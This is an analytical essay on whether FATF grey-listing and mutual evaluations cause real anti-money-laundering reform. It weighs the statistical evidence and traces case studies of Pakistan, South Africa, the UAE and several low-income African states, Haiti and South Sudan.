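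Some of the reforms in lower-resource states went beyond written law. Only certain well-developed economies used to have financial intelligence units, and now nearly every country has one. The Egmont Group, through which these units exchange information, grew from 13 members in 1995 to 165 in 2020. But the FATF found that only a low percentage of the people assigned to investigate laundering and trace assets had adequate skills.

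### Why these figures can't show that listing worked

The FATF presents the rise from 36% to 76% as proof that its evaluations and follow-up have a positive impact. They may, but the comparison can't establish it. The earlier figure covers 176 countries, compared with 120 for the later one, and is based on an older version of the standards. Almost every country also went through the process, so the totals include no group of unevaluated countries for comparison.

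Comparing listed countries with unlisted ones does not by itself show the list's effect, because the FATF lists countries that have done badly. A country that fails 25 of the 40 Recommendations can fix ten with a few bills, while a country that fails only five has much less room to improve. Listed countries should therefore improve faster on average even if the list has no effect. Some would also have reformed without being listed, for example because a new government had promised to fight corruption.

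Fear of being listed also makes the list look less effective than it is. Suppose a country gets a bad evaluation, passes six laws during its observation year and so avoids being listed. A researcher who compares listed and unlisted countries will count those reforms as progress by an unlisted country, even though the list caused them. Nobody knows whether this error is larger than the one in the opposite direction.

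The FATF's rules make a fairer comparison possible. The FATF normally reviews a country with failing grades for listing only if the country also meets a further test, such as having a money supply above $5 billion. Some very small economies therefore avoid review with grades that would put a bigger country at risk. Researchers could compare the reforms of countries just above and just below the $5 billion line. Lagarda and Verastegui address some of the same problems by comparing the weeks or months around a listing, but they measure flows of money, not reforms.

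The grades are also hard to use for measuring change, because only some of them are updated. After an evaluation, a country that has changed its laws can ask for better technical compliance grades, and the FATF's totals include these upgrades. For the Recommendation on assessing risk, the share of countries with a good enough grade rose from just over 50% at the time of the evaluation to 75% after follow-up. The effectiveness grades in the totals all date from the original evaluation, so a country's published effectiveness grade would stay the same whether it tripled its number of trained investigators the year after the inspectors' visit or lost them all.

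It is very hard to say whether listing raises effectiveness, because most countries have had only one set of effectiveness grades, usually from before the FATF listed them, and removal from the list doesn't produce a new set. The FATF also draws up the action plan, applies the pressure and decides when the country has done enough, so it has some reason to find that its methods work. However, it isn't simply lenient. It published the embarrassing figures on supervision and prosecution itself, and Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, cites Morse's finding that at least 18 official allies of the United States have been on the grey list.

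The most convincing causal evidence is about evaluations rather than listing. The FATF and the regional bodies set the order of evaluations years ahead, based mainly on the order in the previous round, so the date of a country's evaluation has little to do with whether its government is inclined to reform at the time. Fracassi and colleagues used this timing to compare each country evaluated in the fourth round with five countries that had similar income, population and earlier compliance but no evaluation at around the same time. They followed the countries from two years before the evaluation to four years after.

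Countries that went through an evaluation detected 31% more cases of money laundering than the comparison group. This is a change in what police and prosecutors did, not just in the laws. However, governments report these cases to the United Nations themselves, and a ministry expecting inspectors may also start to count its cases more carefully. The comparison excludes countries that reported no data before or after their evaluation, which probably include many of the poorest. Some of the evaluated countries later went onto the grey list, so listing could also explain part of the increase.

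Fracassi and colleagues used data that run to May 2025 and include 194 jurisdictions from the fourth round, many more than the FATF had in 2022. They also found that over 85% of the improvement in technical compliance came in the roughly three years between an evaluation and its follow-up report. In the seven or so years before the next evaluation, the average grade rose by only 0.07 points. Governments may work hard while someone is checking and then stop. The slowdown may also reflect a harder test, because the second period ends with a new evaluation under revised standards, and a country could have improved steadily and still received the same grade.

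### Whether the reforms are only on paper

Critics say that many governments have learned to satisfy inspectors without doing much about dirty money. Azinge-Egbiri (2021) argued that countries in sub-Saharan Africa strategically project compliance to the FATF in this way. The FATF partly agrees, saying that many countries take a "tick box" approach to adopting laws and don't focus on results.

The timing of countries' risk assessments supports the critics. The FATF wants each country to assess how criminals launder money there and then direct its police and supervisors accordingly. In a sample of 59 evaluations, more than 90% of the countries had done such an assessment, but nearly two thirds had completed it in the year before the inspectors arrived. About a third of those had finished less than six months before the visit. An assessment completed that late can't have changed much by the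 time the inspectors came, and it's hard to believe that so many countries chose that timing by coincidence.

Enforcement followed a similar pattern. All 59 countries had laws that let courts confiscate criminals' assets, but few seemed to make confiscation a priority. Almost 90% of the 120 jurisdictions gave their supervisors adequate legal powers, but in the sample, supervisors' penalties had little or no effect in 59% of cases. Investigators most often pursued "self-laundering", in which criminals hide the proceeds of their own crimes, usually with simple methods and small sums. Prosecutors who need to show inspectors more cases have good reason to choose these because they are easier. Investigators rarely went after the professionals who launder money for organised crime.

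Rich countries also enforce their laws weakly. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Launderings Costs*, reports that 96% of states satisfy the FATF's rule on making money laundering a crime, yet banks often fail to screen customers as the law requires. Documents leaked from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. Researchers have also posed as suspicious customers to test banks in many countries, and found that many were still willing to do business. Banks in wealthy countries were among the worst. Switzerland can afford to supervise its banks, so a lack of capacity can't fully explain weak enforcement.

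Defenders of the FATF reply that laws have to come before results. A prosecutor can't charge anyone with laundering until it is a crime, and a financial intelligence unit has nothing to analyse until banks have a duty to report to it. The *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (2022) calls technical compliance fundamentally important for an effective system. The ministers also admit that not all countries have achieved effectiveness and promise to fix the significant technical gaps in their own laws. On this view, the difference between 76% and 21% is to be expected partway through a long process. More than half of the countries in the FATF's sample had just done their first risk assessment, and the FATF says that low grades often reflect a lack of time to act on one.

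The argument is reasonable for a country that passed its main laws two years before its evaluation, but much less convincing for the FATF's own members. Many of them have had laws against money laundering since the 1990s and have plenty of money for enforcement, yet only 17% supervised effectively and 32% prosecuted effectively. Time and money aren't enough to make the laws effective, though they evidently help, since the other 91 jurisdictions did far worse on both measures.

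The new round of evaluations will give most countries a second set of effectiveness grades, which will allow a proper test of the disagreement between defenders and critics. If the defenders are right, countries that passed their laws early in the last round should now be catching and convicting more launderers. If those countries' grades for supervision and prosecution have hardly changed after ten years, the critics have the better explanation.

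### Crime and criminal money

A country that prosecutes many launderers may not have less crime. Morse did not study whether the lists reduce laundering or terrorist financing. Zerden notes that she calls this a crucial question for further research. Only a few researchers have tried to answer it.

Fracassi and colleagues used the method that showed the 31% rise in detected laundering to look for changes in other crimes. They found no measurable effect of evaluations on corruption, bribery or fraud, or on prosecutions, convictions and victims of human trafficking. They also found none on drug overdoses, drug treatment or the street prices of heroin and cocaine. If tighter controls made laundering more expensive, one might expect traffickers to pass some of that cost on to their customers through higher prices.

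This doesn't prove that the controls fail to reduce crime. The crime data are unreliable, and four years may be too short for new laws to come into force and for criminals to adjust. Better enforcement can also reduce the number of crimes committed while increasing the share that is recorded, and the two effects may cancel out in the statistics. Launderers may also move to a country with weaker controls. Crime at home might then fall with no reduction worldwide, or stay the same because local criminals send their money abroad.

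The results for terrorism look worse for the FATF, but they are harder to interpret. Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags* describes doctoral research by Jessica Davis, who runs the consultancy. She used Morse's record of listings, extended to 2018, to model the number of terrorist attacks and of people killed and injured in each country. Her models control for earlier attacks, the quality of regulation, autocratic government and the size of remittances, among other things. Terrorism was still rising in countries three years after the FATF listed them. She chose that delay to give technical assistance and other reforms time to work. The result was statistically significant in seven of her eight models.

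Listing is very unlikely to have caused the attacks. Syria and Yemen, for example, were already on the list when civil wars broke out there for reasons unrelated to the FATF. A control for past attacks can't fully account for a war that starts later. Davis calls the findings preliminary and does not think they are a reason to abandon the FATF's process. But the findings count against any claim that listing brings a quick and visible fall in terrorism.

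The choice of data also matters. Davis (2024), in *Measuring the Impact of CTF Legislation*, compared two widely used databases of terrorist attacks, one that includes domestic and international attacks and one that includes only attacks that cross borders. She warns that researchers should expect different results from the two when testing policies against terrorist financing. Such policies might do more against a foreign network that relies on bank transfers than against a local group that funds itself through theft and extortion, and a single total for all attacks would hide the difference.

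The most quoted measure of the system's performance is the share of criminal money that authorities recover. Estimates collected by Fracassi and colleagues range from 0.1 to 1.1%. They also cite an estimate that $3.1 trillion in illicit funds passed through the financial system in 2023, which would put recoveries between about $3 billion and $34 billion a year. Financial firms spend far more than that complying with the rules, an estimated $200 billion to $400 billion a year, though recovering money is not the rules' only purpose.

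But recovery rates don't measure deterrence, which is much of the purpose of the controls. Some people never commit a crime because they couldn't safely spend the proceeds, and others have to pay professional launderers or use slower and riskier methods. If the police seize 1% of whatever criminal money there is, the recovery rate is 1% whether the controls prevented half of all laundering or deterred nobody. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would need to know how much laundering there would have been without the controls, and even the estimates of how much there is now are little better than guesses.

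## Pakistan and South Africa: two middle-income states under pressure

The order of events in a single country can sometimes show why its government acted, which averages over dozens of countries can't. Pakistan spent 52 months on the grey list and South Africa 32, and each completed every item in its plan. Neither is rich, but both have large civil services and working courts, so a shortage of trained staff explains less of their difficulties than it would in a poorer state. Their governments mostly had to decide to pursue people they had previously left alone.

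### Pakistan's two action plans

Pakistan had been on the list from 2012 to 2015, according to the Basel Institute on Governance, a Swiss anti-corruption organisation. The FATF put it back in June 2018, unusually, before Pakistan's evaluation had been published. The institute converts evaluation grades into percentages, and in the report published in October 2019 Pakistan scored 39% for technical compliance and 3% for effectiveness. It received one of the top two grades on only 10 of the 40 Recommendations, and the lowest possible grade on 10 of the 11 effectiveness outcomes.

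The first action plan had 27 items, mostly about terrorist financing. Parliament passed most of the legislation in 2020. A timeline in Islamabad Scene shows it approving at least six FATF-related bills by mid-September, three of them on a single day, five weeks before the FATF was due to judge Pakistan's progress. In October the FATF counted 21 of the 27 items as complete. By February 2021 three were left, and by June only one, which required Pakistan to show that it was investigating and prosecuting the senior leaders of groups on the United Nations' terrorism list. Dawn's *Whitelisted* recounts that the FATF added seven more items that June, mainly about money laundering.

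Those leaders had been almost immune from punishment. Hafiz Saeed founded Lashkar-e-Taiba, which India and the United States blame for the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Pakistan had detained and released him several times, with the latest release in November 2017. In February 2020, days before an FATF plenary, a court in Lahore convicted him of terrorist financing, and he received further sentences that November and in April 2022. Another court convicted Zakiur Rehman Lakhvi, a commander of the same group, in January 2021.

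24 News HD's *FATF excludes Pakistan from grey list* reports that in 2021 the FATF also expected Pakistan to prosecute leaders including Masood Azhar, the head of Jaish-e-Mohammed. The group had claimed the February 2019 suicide bombing at Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir, which killed 40 Indian paramilitary police. No Pakistani court had convicted Azhar when Pakistan left the list.

Inspectors visited in September 2022, and the FATF removed Pakistan from the grey list the next month. By then Pakistan had one of the top two grades on 38 of the 40 Recommendations, according to IFAC, the international accountants' federation. That was an impressive rise from 10 in under three years but, as usual, nobody regraded effectiveness. The Daily Times reported that T. Raja Kumar, then the FATF's president, said a team had verified that Pakistan had the "commitment and capacity to sustain these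 reforms".

Some of the reforms did build capacity. The national accountants' institute became responsible for checking that accountants follow the anti-money-laundering rules, and the anti-corruption bureau set up a cell to counter money laundering and terrorist financing in July 2021.

Four years later Pakistan is still off the list, but it is harder to say whether its enforcement has lasted, because much of the commentary since then comes from Indians and Pakistanis with a stake in the answer. Ahmed (2026), in *India's FATF play and Pakistan's institutional answer*, defends the country's record but worries about gaps between its agencies, where a suspicious-payment report never becomes an investigation or an investigation never reaches court. He advises Pakistan to assemble a dossier of convictions, frozen assets and charity inspections before India can make its case, and says it "has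 to win the file". Such a dossier needs real cases, but a government that thinks this way may put more effort into documenting its cases than into choosing the ones that matter.

### What listing caused in Pakistan

Saeed's convictions are the best evidence that the list led Pakistan to do something it would not otherwise have done. UN sanctions and an American reward of $10 million, offered in 2012, had not kept him in prison. The convictions came only after the FATF made cases of this kind a condition for leaving the list, and the first came just before a plenary.

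But Pakistan was under other pressures at the same time. After the Pulwama bombing, India carried out an air strike inside Pakistan, and within days the Pakistani government took over 182 religious schools and detained more than 100 people. Police arrested Saeed in July 2019, five days before Pakistan's prime minister met the American president in Washington. In the same month, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) approved a $6 billion loan to Pakistan, with conditions that included measures to help the country get off the grey list.

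The part of the IMF's programme that covered these reforms came from the FATF's plan, so the two are not really rival explanations. But the IMF may have provided much of the pressure to carry the reforms out. Pakistan was short of foreign currency and needed the loan, which gave its finance ministry a more immediate reason to act than the chance that foreign banks would grow cautious. A listed country that didn't need an IMF loan might have moved more slowly.

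Pakistan's earlier listing also counts against the idea that listing builds lasting enforcement. The country satisfied the FATF in 2015, was back on the list three years later, and then received nearly the lowest possible grades for effectiveness. The second listing probably determined which laws Pakistan passed and when. The convictions more likely required the combination of the listing, American pressure and the danger of war with India.

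### South Africa's 22 items

South Africa's evaluation, published in October 2021, gave it one of the two lowest grades on 20 of the 40 Recommendations and on all 11 outcomes. The government used the time before a listing decision to change the law. In December 2022 it enacted a statute that amended five laws and, among other things, made companies and trusts disclose who really owns them. It also extended the laundering rules to crypto firms and dealers in expensive goods. The FATF still listed the country in February 2023, with a plan of 22 items.

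Most of the statutes now existed, so few of the items could be completed just by drafting documents. One that could was an updated assessment of terrorist-financing risk. Several concerned supervision, such as inspecting lawyers and estate agents and fining firms that broke the rules. The rest required police and prosecutors to ask other countries for evidence more often, make more use of financial intelligence, confiscate more assets and bring more cases.

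South Africa's progress was slow at first. It had satisfied the FATF on five items by February 2024, eight by June, 16 by October and 20 by February 2025. The last two required a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions, one for complex money laundering and the other for terrorist financing. Pakistan's first plan had also stalled over investigations and prosecutions.

South Africa also budgeted R14 billion, about $740 million, for agencies that fight financial crime, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway. In *Treasury on South Africa South Africa exiting FATF greylist* (2025), National Treasury thanks the European Union, Britain, the United States, Switzerland and the World Bank for technical assistance. FATF assessors visited at the end of July 2025, and South Africa left the list that October.

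### Reforms that South Africa had other reasons to make

South Africa was already trying to repair its law enforcement. During the presidency of Jacob Zuma, from 2009 to 2018, politically connected businesspeople gained influence over state companies and the agencies that should have investigated them. South Africans call this "state capture". A judicial inquiry, the Zondo Commission, investigated it for four years and finished in 2022. In *South Africa's exit from the FATF grey list* (2025), the South African Revenue Service (SARS) blames the grey-listing on weaknesses that state capture had made worse.

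Much of the new capacity therefore has two possible causes. U4 counts the Fusion Centre, where several agencies work together on financial crime, among the reforms of the observation year. But the government had set it up in 2020, before the evaluation report appeared, to pursue corruption in pandemic spending. In 2024 a temporary unit of prosecutors created to handle state-capture cases became a permanent directorate with its own investigators. That was also a response to the inquiry, although the unit's cases counted towards the FATF's items too. Unlike Pakistan, South Africa had no IMF programme with conditions attached, which removes one complication.

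The omnibus statute is easier to attribute to FATF pressure. Ministers introduced it in August 2022, six months before the listing decision, and the president signed it that December. Many of its changes, such as ownership registers for companies and trusts, came directly from the evaluation. Without the FATF's deadline, some would probably have come years later.

Fear of economic damage helped in South Africa too, though it seems to have exceeded the evidence. The head of Business Leadership South Africa, a lobby group for large firms, expected losses of up to 3% of GDP if the listing dragged on. In a 2022 study summarised by U4, Mariani and Nel looked at earlier listings and did not expect a large economic impact. They found no sign that Uganda, Ethiopia or Tunisia had lost capital after the FATF listed them.

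In early July 2025, before South Africa left the grey list, a provincial police chief alleged that criminal syndicates had infiltrated the police, the prosecution service and the courts. The president appointed the Madlanga Commission to investigate. About three weeks after the allegations, the FATF's assessors arrived to confirm the reforms in the country's action plan. South Africa could satisfy them on these reforms even if part of the police force was working for criminals.

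Worries that South Africa could return to the grey list have grown since then. Peyper (2026) reports in *SA faces tougher FATF review as Madlanga allegations mount* that the Treasury has warned that the country's ability to investigate and prosecute organised crime could come under scrutiny. Goko (2026) reports in *South Africa risks return to money-laundering grey list* that by October 2026 stalled anti-corruption reforms had created a significant risk of relisting.

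The government's own updated risk assessments, described in allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), are more telling because officials had little to gain from admitting problems. They identify the main weaknesses as the accuracy of ownership information, investigative capacity, and turning financial intelligence into prosecutions and recovered assets. The action plan covered all of these, and the FATF had declared it complete 14 months earlier. The plan may have brought real improvement from a very low base, but it clearly did not fully resolve these weaknesses.

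South Africa's new evaluation, which began in early 2026 according to allAfrica's *We Checked* (2026), ends in October 2027. The Treasury expects the FATF to look for successful investigations, prosecutions and sanctions. Fifteen poor grades for technical compliance are now enough to bring a country under closer review, down from 20. The reviewers will also grade South Africa's effectiveness again, which nobody has yet done for Pakistan.

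### Charities and hurried laws

Charities can carry money to armed groups, so the FATF's standards cover charities, but only those at real risk of such abuse. Governments in a hurry tend to regulate all charities, because writing a general rule is quicker than judging which ones are risky.

South Africa's omnibus bill originally required every non-profit organisation to register with the state. Charities objected, so parliament narrowed the duty to organisations that send money or provide services abroad, which spared thousands of community groups from registering. The government's 2026 risk assessment supports the charities' objection. It concludes that the "vast majority" of non-profits are not exposed to terrorist financing, and that the risk lies with a small number working across borders in conflict zones.

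Pakistan's charities had less success. Sindh, Khyber Pakhtunkhwa and Balochistan provinces passed laws in 2019 that tightened registration and oversight. One of the bills from September 2020 gave officials in Islamabad wide powers over religious endowments, which pay for mosques, shrines and schools. The opposition-controlled Senate had rejected it, but the government then called a joint sitting of both houses and passed it there as the opposition walked out. Opposition parties accused ministers of using the FATF as a pretext for powers it had not asked for. Ministers replied that the opposition was using the bills as leverage to weaken the anti-corruption law.

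Some of the pressure on Pakistan's charities did not come from the list. In late 2018 the government told 18 international aid groups to leave, under a 2015 policy that reflected the security services' suspicion of foreign organisations. But the FATF gives a government that already wants to control charities a respectable reason to do so, and outsiders cannot tell from the grades which motive was at work.

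### India, the United States and Pakistan's listing

Pakistan has long said that India uses the FATF as a political weapon, and Indian politicians have supplied some of the evidence. In 2021 India's foreign minister told members of the governing party that Pakistan was on the grey list because of India's efforts. Nanjappa (2026), in *India to sharpen offensive against Pak at FATF*, attributes the 2018 listing to sustained action by India, the United States and their allies. Publicly, however, India's ambassador to the UN called the FATF's work "technical, evidence-based", according to IANS's *India backs FATF, rebuts Pakistan's attacks on anti-terror financing body* (2026).

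The way Pakistan was listed supports the complaint. Most countries come under review because of poor grades, but a member can also nominate a country it considers a threat to the financial system. By early 2023 the FATF had used nomination to list a country only once, when the United States nominated Pakistan. China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey reportedly resisted at first, and the listing went ahead after China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections.

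The grades published in 2019 are the best evidence against this. Pakistan received 30 poor grades on the Recommendations, where 20 were enough for a review, and ten "low" grades on effectiveness, where six were enough. It would have qualified for review without Washington's involvement. Politics probably brought the listing forward by a couple of years rather than creating the grounds for it.

India's influence has also been limited since then. The FATF removed Pakistan from the list by consensus in 2022, although a Pakistani minister said that India alone had opposed the removal (The News, *Pakistan removed from FATF grey list*). After fighting between the two countries in 2025, India tried to get Pakistan relisted and failed. In October 2026 it raised Azhar's case at the plenary. Pakistan claims that Azhar is in Afghanistan, which the Taliban deny (Hindustan Times, *India set to corner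 Pakistan on Masood Azhar issue at FATF meet*, 2026). The FATF's president, Giles Thomson, responded that Pakistan was taking measures against terrorist financing (Hindustan Times, *FATF chief*, 2026), and the plenary left Pakistan off the list. An Indian official, Vivek Aggarwal, has been the FATF's vice-president since July. As Ahmed concedes, this gives India access to the agenda but no power to list a country on its own.

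### Quick exits and missing names

Critics of the FATF also point to the United Arab Emirates, a rich financial centre with powerful allies, which left the grey list in February 2024 after less than two years. Many of them thought Dubai was still a haven for illicit gold and for Russians avoiding sanctions. The European Parliament agreed, and that April it blocked a plan to remove the country from the European Union's own high-risk list. The EU did not remove it until 2025.

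| State | Time on the list | Months | Action items | Months per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | June 2018 to October 2022 | 52 | 34 | 1.5 |
| United Arab Emirates | March 2022 to February 2024 | 23 | 15 | 1.5 |
| South Africa | February 2023 to October 2025 | 32 | 22 | 1.5 |

The Emirates left the grey list no faster than the other two countries, relative to the length of its plan. Three cases are too few to prove much, and some plan items take far more work than others. But the comparison suggests that if the FATF favoured the Emirates, it did so when it wrote the plan or decided what counted as completion, where outsiders would find it hard to detect.

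On 24 February 2023, the same day it listed South Africa, the FATF suspended Russia's membership because of the invasion of Ukraine. It confirmed in October 2025 that the suspension still stood. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to put Russia on the black list, without success. Not listing Russia is defensible under the FATF's usual rules, since Russia's 2019 evaluation was too good to trigger a review. But Pakistan's listing showed that members can list a country before it has any grades if too few of them object. In practice, three or four objectors can stop a decision. Russia still has that many supporters among the members, while Pakistan had too few by mid-2018.

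The FATF generally answers charges of bias by saying that listings follow published grades, that removals follow verified reforms, and that it makes every decision by consensus. The record partly supports this. Pakistan's grades were terrible, South Africa's were poor, and both left the list after completing their plans. But the members also decide which grades lead to a review, and they have set those rules in ways that protect themselves.

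In a review of its procedures that began in 2019, the FATF considered a rule that would have brought a country under scrutiny for a "low" rating on any one of the 11 outcomes. The rule would at first have applied only to the FATF's own members. The United States would have come under scrutiny in 2016 because its authorities could not reliably find out who owned American companies. Canada, China, Austria and Saudi Arabia would also have come under scrutiny. Britain and several regional bodies supported the rule, but other members blocked it. Members also rejected a proposal to give more weight to the Recommendations on company and trust ownership, on which many rich countries do badly.

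Of the 65 jurisdictions that the FATF listed between 2010 and 2020, none belonged to the G7, and only Argentina and Turkey belonged to the G20. Bias against small economies is less obvious, since only 28 of the 65 were in the bottom half of the world by GDP. The current thresholds catch countries that are weak in most areas and miss those with one very serious gap, even if far more dirty money passes through that gap.

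The FATF has since partly addressed the criticism. In October 2024 it decided to concentrate reviews in the new round on its own members and richer countries, and said it expected about half as many low-capacity countries to come under review. Thomson, who led the British delegation when members blocked the stricter rule, complained at the time that the FATF had no real leverage over large countries with major problems in one or two areas. He is now serving a two-year term as president, and his stated priorities are fraud, risk-based regulation and information sharing. Any new attempt to lower the threshold would need the consent of the countries it would newly cover.

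## Mozambique, Burkina Faso and the Democratic Republic of the Congo: reform with outside help

Mozambique, Burkina Faso and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) are much poorer than Pakistan or South Africa. All three were fighting armed groups while they were on the grey list, and soldiers overthrew Burkina Faso's government twice in 2022. These countries are the closest thing to a test of whether the FATF's process can build regulatory capacity in states that have very little.

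According to the FATF, all three states strengthened the offices that handle financial crime, and all three have left the grey list. Whether the new staff have caught many launderers is less clear, because the FATF credits these states mostly with acquiring people, money and plans, and it publishes no figures for the staff they hired or the cases they brought.

### Three low-income states that left the list

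| | Burkina Faso | Mozambique | DRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | February 2021 to October 2025 | October 2022 to October 2025 | October 2022 to October 2026 |
| Months | 56 | 36 | 48 |
| Regional body | GIABA (West Africa) | ESAAMLG (eastern and southern Africa) | GABAC (Central Africa) |
| Staff, money and training | More staff, training and budget for the financial intelligence unit; more resources for every supervisor; training for police and prosecutors | More staff for the financial intelligence unit; money and staff for supervisors; training for police | Adequate resources for the financial intelligence unit; training and resources for those who investigate terrorist financing |
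| Activity and results | More requests to other countries for evidence; reports of suspicious payments from a wider range of firms; confiscation of criminal assets as a policy goal | More financial intelligence sent to the authorities; police shown to be capable of using it in investigations | Working sanctions against those who finance terrorism and weapons of mass destruction |

All three countries almost certainly started with very poor grades for effectiveness. A state has at least a year between its evaluation and its listing, so the reports on these three were finished by late 2021 and are included in the FATF's 2022 figures. Those figures show that almost none of the jurisdictions outside the FATF's membership, which include these three, prosecuted money laundering effectively.

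The DRC's plan had 23 measures, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). At 48 months, that is about 2.1 months per measure, compared with 1.5 for Pakistan, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. In October 2025, three years after the listing, the FATF noted that all the DRC's deadlines had expired. The country still had to put a plan for supervision into practice, investigate terrorist financing and show that its financial sanctions worked. Eight months later, the FATF judged the whole plan substantially complete. Inspectors visited in September 2026, after the FATF had warned that the public health situation might make a visit unsafe.

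Agence Afrique's *La Côte d’Ivoire et la RDC retirées officiellement de la liste grise* reported that the DRC had finished its plan on time. This is hard to reconcile with the FATF's earlier statement, unless the FATF had extended the deadlines. The FATF also wrote in 2025 that Burkina Faso and Mozambique had finished "within agreed timeframes", so the phrase may just be its standard wording for countries that leave the list.

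### What the new staff have done

The FATF's closing statement on Burkina Faso lists ten reforms. Four are mainly about resources or training, a larger share than one might expect from the FATF's grades. Burkina Faso got credit for equipping its investigators, but none of the ten reforms is a rise in investigations or prosecutions. South Africa had to show such a rise, and items of this kind took it and Pakistan the longest to complete.

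Some of Mozambique's reforms had barely started when it left the grey list. The FATF credited the government with giving officials enough resources "to commence" collecting information on who really owns companies, and with beginning to carry out a national strategy against terrorist financing. A full ownership register could take years, and the FATF will not be monitoring that work.

The DRC's last months on the list raise a similar doubt. One of its outstanding tasks in October 2025 was to identify and investigate terrorist financing. The closest item among the completed reforms in the June 2026 update, FATF's *grey list* (2026), is "strengthening the capabilities" of investigators and prosecutors. The FATF may have seen real cases and summarised them loosely, but investigators can be trained without ever opening an investigation.

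Staff and budgets are the right place to start when judging the weakest states. A prosecutor can't follow money through several banks without analysts, and a government told to produce more cases before it has analysts will probably produce trivial ones. But the FATF's wording doesn't show how much each country gained. The description "additional hiring, training and budget" would fit Burkina Faso's financial intelligence unit whether the unit had grown from 10 analysts to 12 or from 10 to 50.

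These reforms may have had causes other than listing. The extra staff and training were part of the action plans, so most presumably came after listing, but governments at war with jihadist groups also have their own reasons to investigate terrorist financing. War does much less to explain why Burkina Faso improved its records of company ownership, or why the DRC appointed supervisors for every type of business outside finance that the FATF's standards cover, such as estate agents and jewel dealers. Reforms like these are better evidence that the FATF changed what the governments did, though they don't show whether the threat or the help mattered more.

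### Who provides the help

The FATF itself mostly gives directions. Experts advise a listed country on where to focus its "often-limited resources" (FATF, 2024), but those resources have to come from the country's own budget or from donors.

The FATF named the organisations that could help low-capacity countries in a 2008 guide for them. According to U4's *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, these were the regional bodies, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations, the Commonwealth Secretariat, a group of offshore banking supervisors, and individual governments. The European Union, which helped South Africa, also pays for training and advisers in poorer countries.

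Outside help includes legal drafting, which improves technical compliance directly, and advice on national risk assessments, for which the World Bank has a standard method. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime supplies goAML, software that banks use to report suspicious payments to the financial intelligence unit. The regional body for Asia and the Pacific also trains investigators, prosecutors and judges. Training and software are more likely than legal drafting to help a state handle later cases, provided that staff stay and the government keeps paying for the computers.

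The regional bodies are the closest source of help for these states, but some have little money. Their member governments provide most of their funding, and donors provide more as long as this doesn't compromise the bodies' impartiality. A UN office that advises on African affairs found that limited resources and technical capacity usually hold such bodies back. Moraes, a scholar cited by U4, argues that they spend a disproportionate share of their effort on checking compliance. ESAAMLG, Mozambique's regional body, has at least set up a forum to coordinate providers of help, and it runs regular training.

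These organisations also evaluate the governments they help, and the two roles can conflict. A regional body trains a country's officials and then evaluates the system they work in. The IMF and the World Bank assist governments and lead some evaluations. Helping a country gives them better knowledge of it, but also a reason to see progress where they have spent money. An outside evaluation of the training would be more convincing than an assessment by the helper or the government.

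Such an evaluation would have to track the people who were trained: how many are still in their jobs after two or three years, who pays their salaries once the donor's project ends, and whether they handle cases without a foreign adviser. Burkina Faso got credit for training police and prosecutors once the training had happened. If half of them had moved to private banks or other ministries a year later, the item would still count as complete. The FATF's closing statements include none of this information, so they can't show whether the assistance had a lasting effect.

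### How much money and skill matter

The cases of Mauritius and Senegal suggest that capacity affects how quickly a country leaves the grey list more than the number of gaps in its laws does. U4 records that in their 2018 evaluations, Mauritius received the lowest grade on 13 of the 40 Recommendations and Senegal on only six. Mauritius got off the list in under two years. Senegal was listed in 2021 and stayed on for more than three years, until the FATF removed it in October 2024 after a successful visit, according to The Paypers' *FATF concludes plenary marks milestones on evaluations and monitoring*.

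Mauritius is a fairly prosperous financial centre whose regulators knew how to do what the plan required. Its financial services commission updated a handbook for the firms it supervises and published an enforcement manual, and its accountancy regulator wrote guidelines and signed up more firms to the UN's reporting platform. In 2021 an observer blamed Senegal's slow progress on a lack of technical capacity, too little money to train staff at financial firms, and the widespread use of cash. The evaluation had identified the problems three years earlier, so any help that arrived before Senegal was listed had not been enough.

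Two countries are too few to establish this, especially as their plans differed and the count leaves out the second-lowest grade. But the comparison is consistent with Burkina Faso and the DRC needing longer, and it suggests that the countries least able to respond to the list's pressure stay under it longest.

Uganda shows that a country can leave the list and later return to it. The FATF first put it under monitoring in the 2013–14 cycle. Uganda then passed several laws on money laundering and terrorism, and in 2014 it opened a Financial Intelligence Authority. It left the list in November 2017 but was back on it by February 2020, after an evaluation that gave it the lowest grade on 21 of the 40 Recommendations. The first action plan clearly hadn't brought Uganda up to the standard of the newer evaluation, but that evaluation was more demanding, so the result doesn't prove that Uganda's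 controls had weakened.

The agency survived, and Uganda joined the Egmont Group in 2019, between its two periods on the list. Other countries' financial intelligence units therefore considered the agency worth exchanging information with. This is better evidence of lasting capacity than anything in the FATF's closing statements on Burkina Faso, Mozambique or the DRC, but only because more time had passed. Uganda left the list for the second time in February 2024.

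The UN office on Africa describes a less successful pattern, in which countries rush laws through under the threat of sanctions and later back away from applying them. It blames weak political will as well as a lack of money and technical knowledge. Laws can change quickly under this pressure. In Vanuatu, a small Pacific island state, parliament promptly amended the law after the country was listed and Australian and American banks closed accounts there. One commentator claimed that the rules for Vanuatu's banks and exporters became tighter than Australia's or Canada's.

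### States that can't leave the list

South Sudan has been on the grey list since June 2021. Five years later, its plan still requires basics such as a fully functioning, independent financial intelligence unit and a law for collecting information on company ownership. In October 2025 the FATF credited it with a manual for training supervisory staff. In June 2026 the five outstanding tasks were worded identically, and the FATF no longer named any specific step the country had taken.

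The FATF called this progress "limited" and asked for strong political and institutional commitment, including support for the agency meant to coordinate the work. So it doesn't think poverty and conflict are the only problem. But another warning does little to help a government that is short of both will and trained people, because the list provides neither the expertise to set up the unit nor the money to pay its staff.

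Haiti joined the list in the same month and has done better, even though armed gangs control much of its capital. By June 2025 it had given its financial intelligence unit adequate resources and introduced risk-based supervision for all financial institutions. A year later it had also completed a national risk assessment. It has six tasks left, including prosecuting money laundering and recovering the proceeds of crime. A small office can keep working in a collapsing state if someone funds and protects it, but prosecutions also need police who can make arrests and courts that are open. Haiti's plan requires evidence of prosecutions, evidence the FATF did not mention when it removed Burkina Faso. A country's removal from the list may therefore depend as much on what its plan requires as on conditions in the country.

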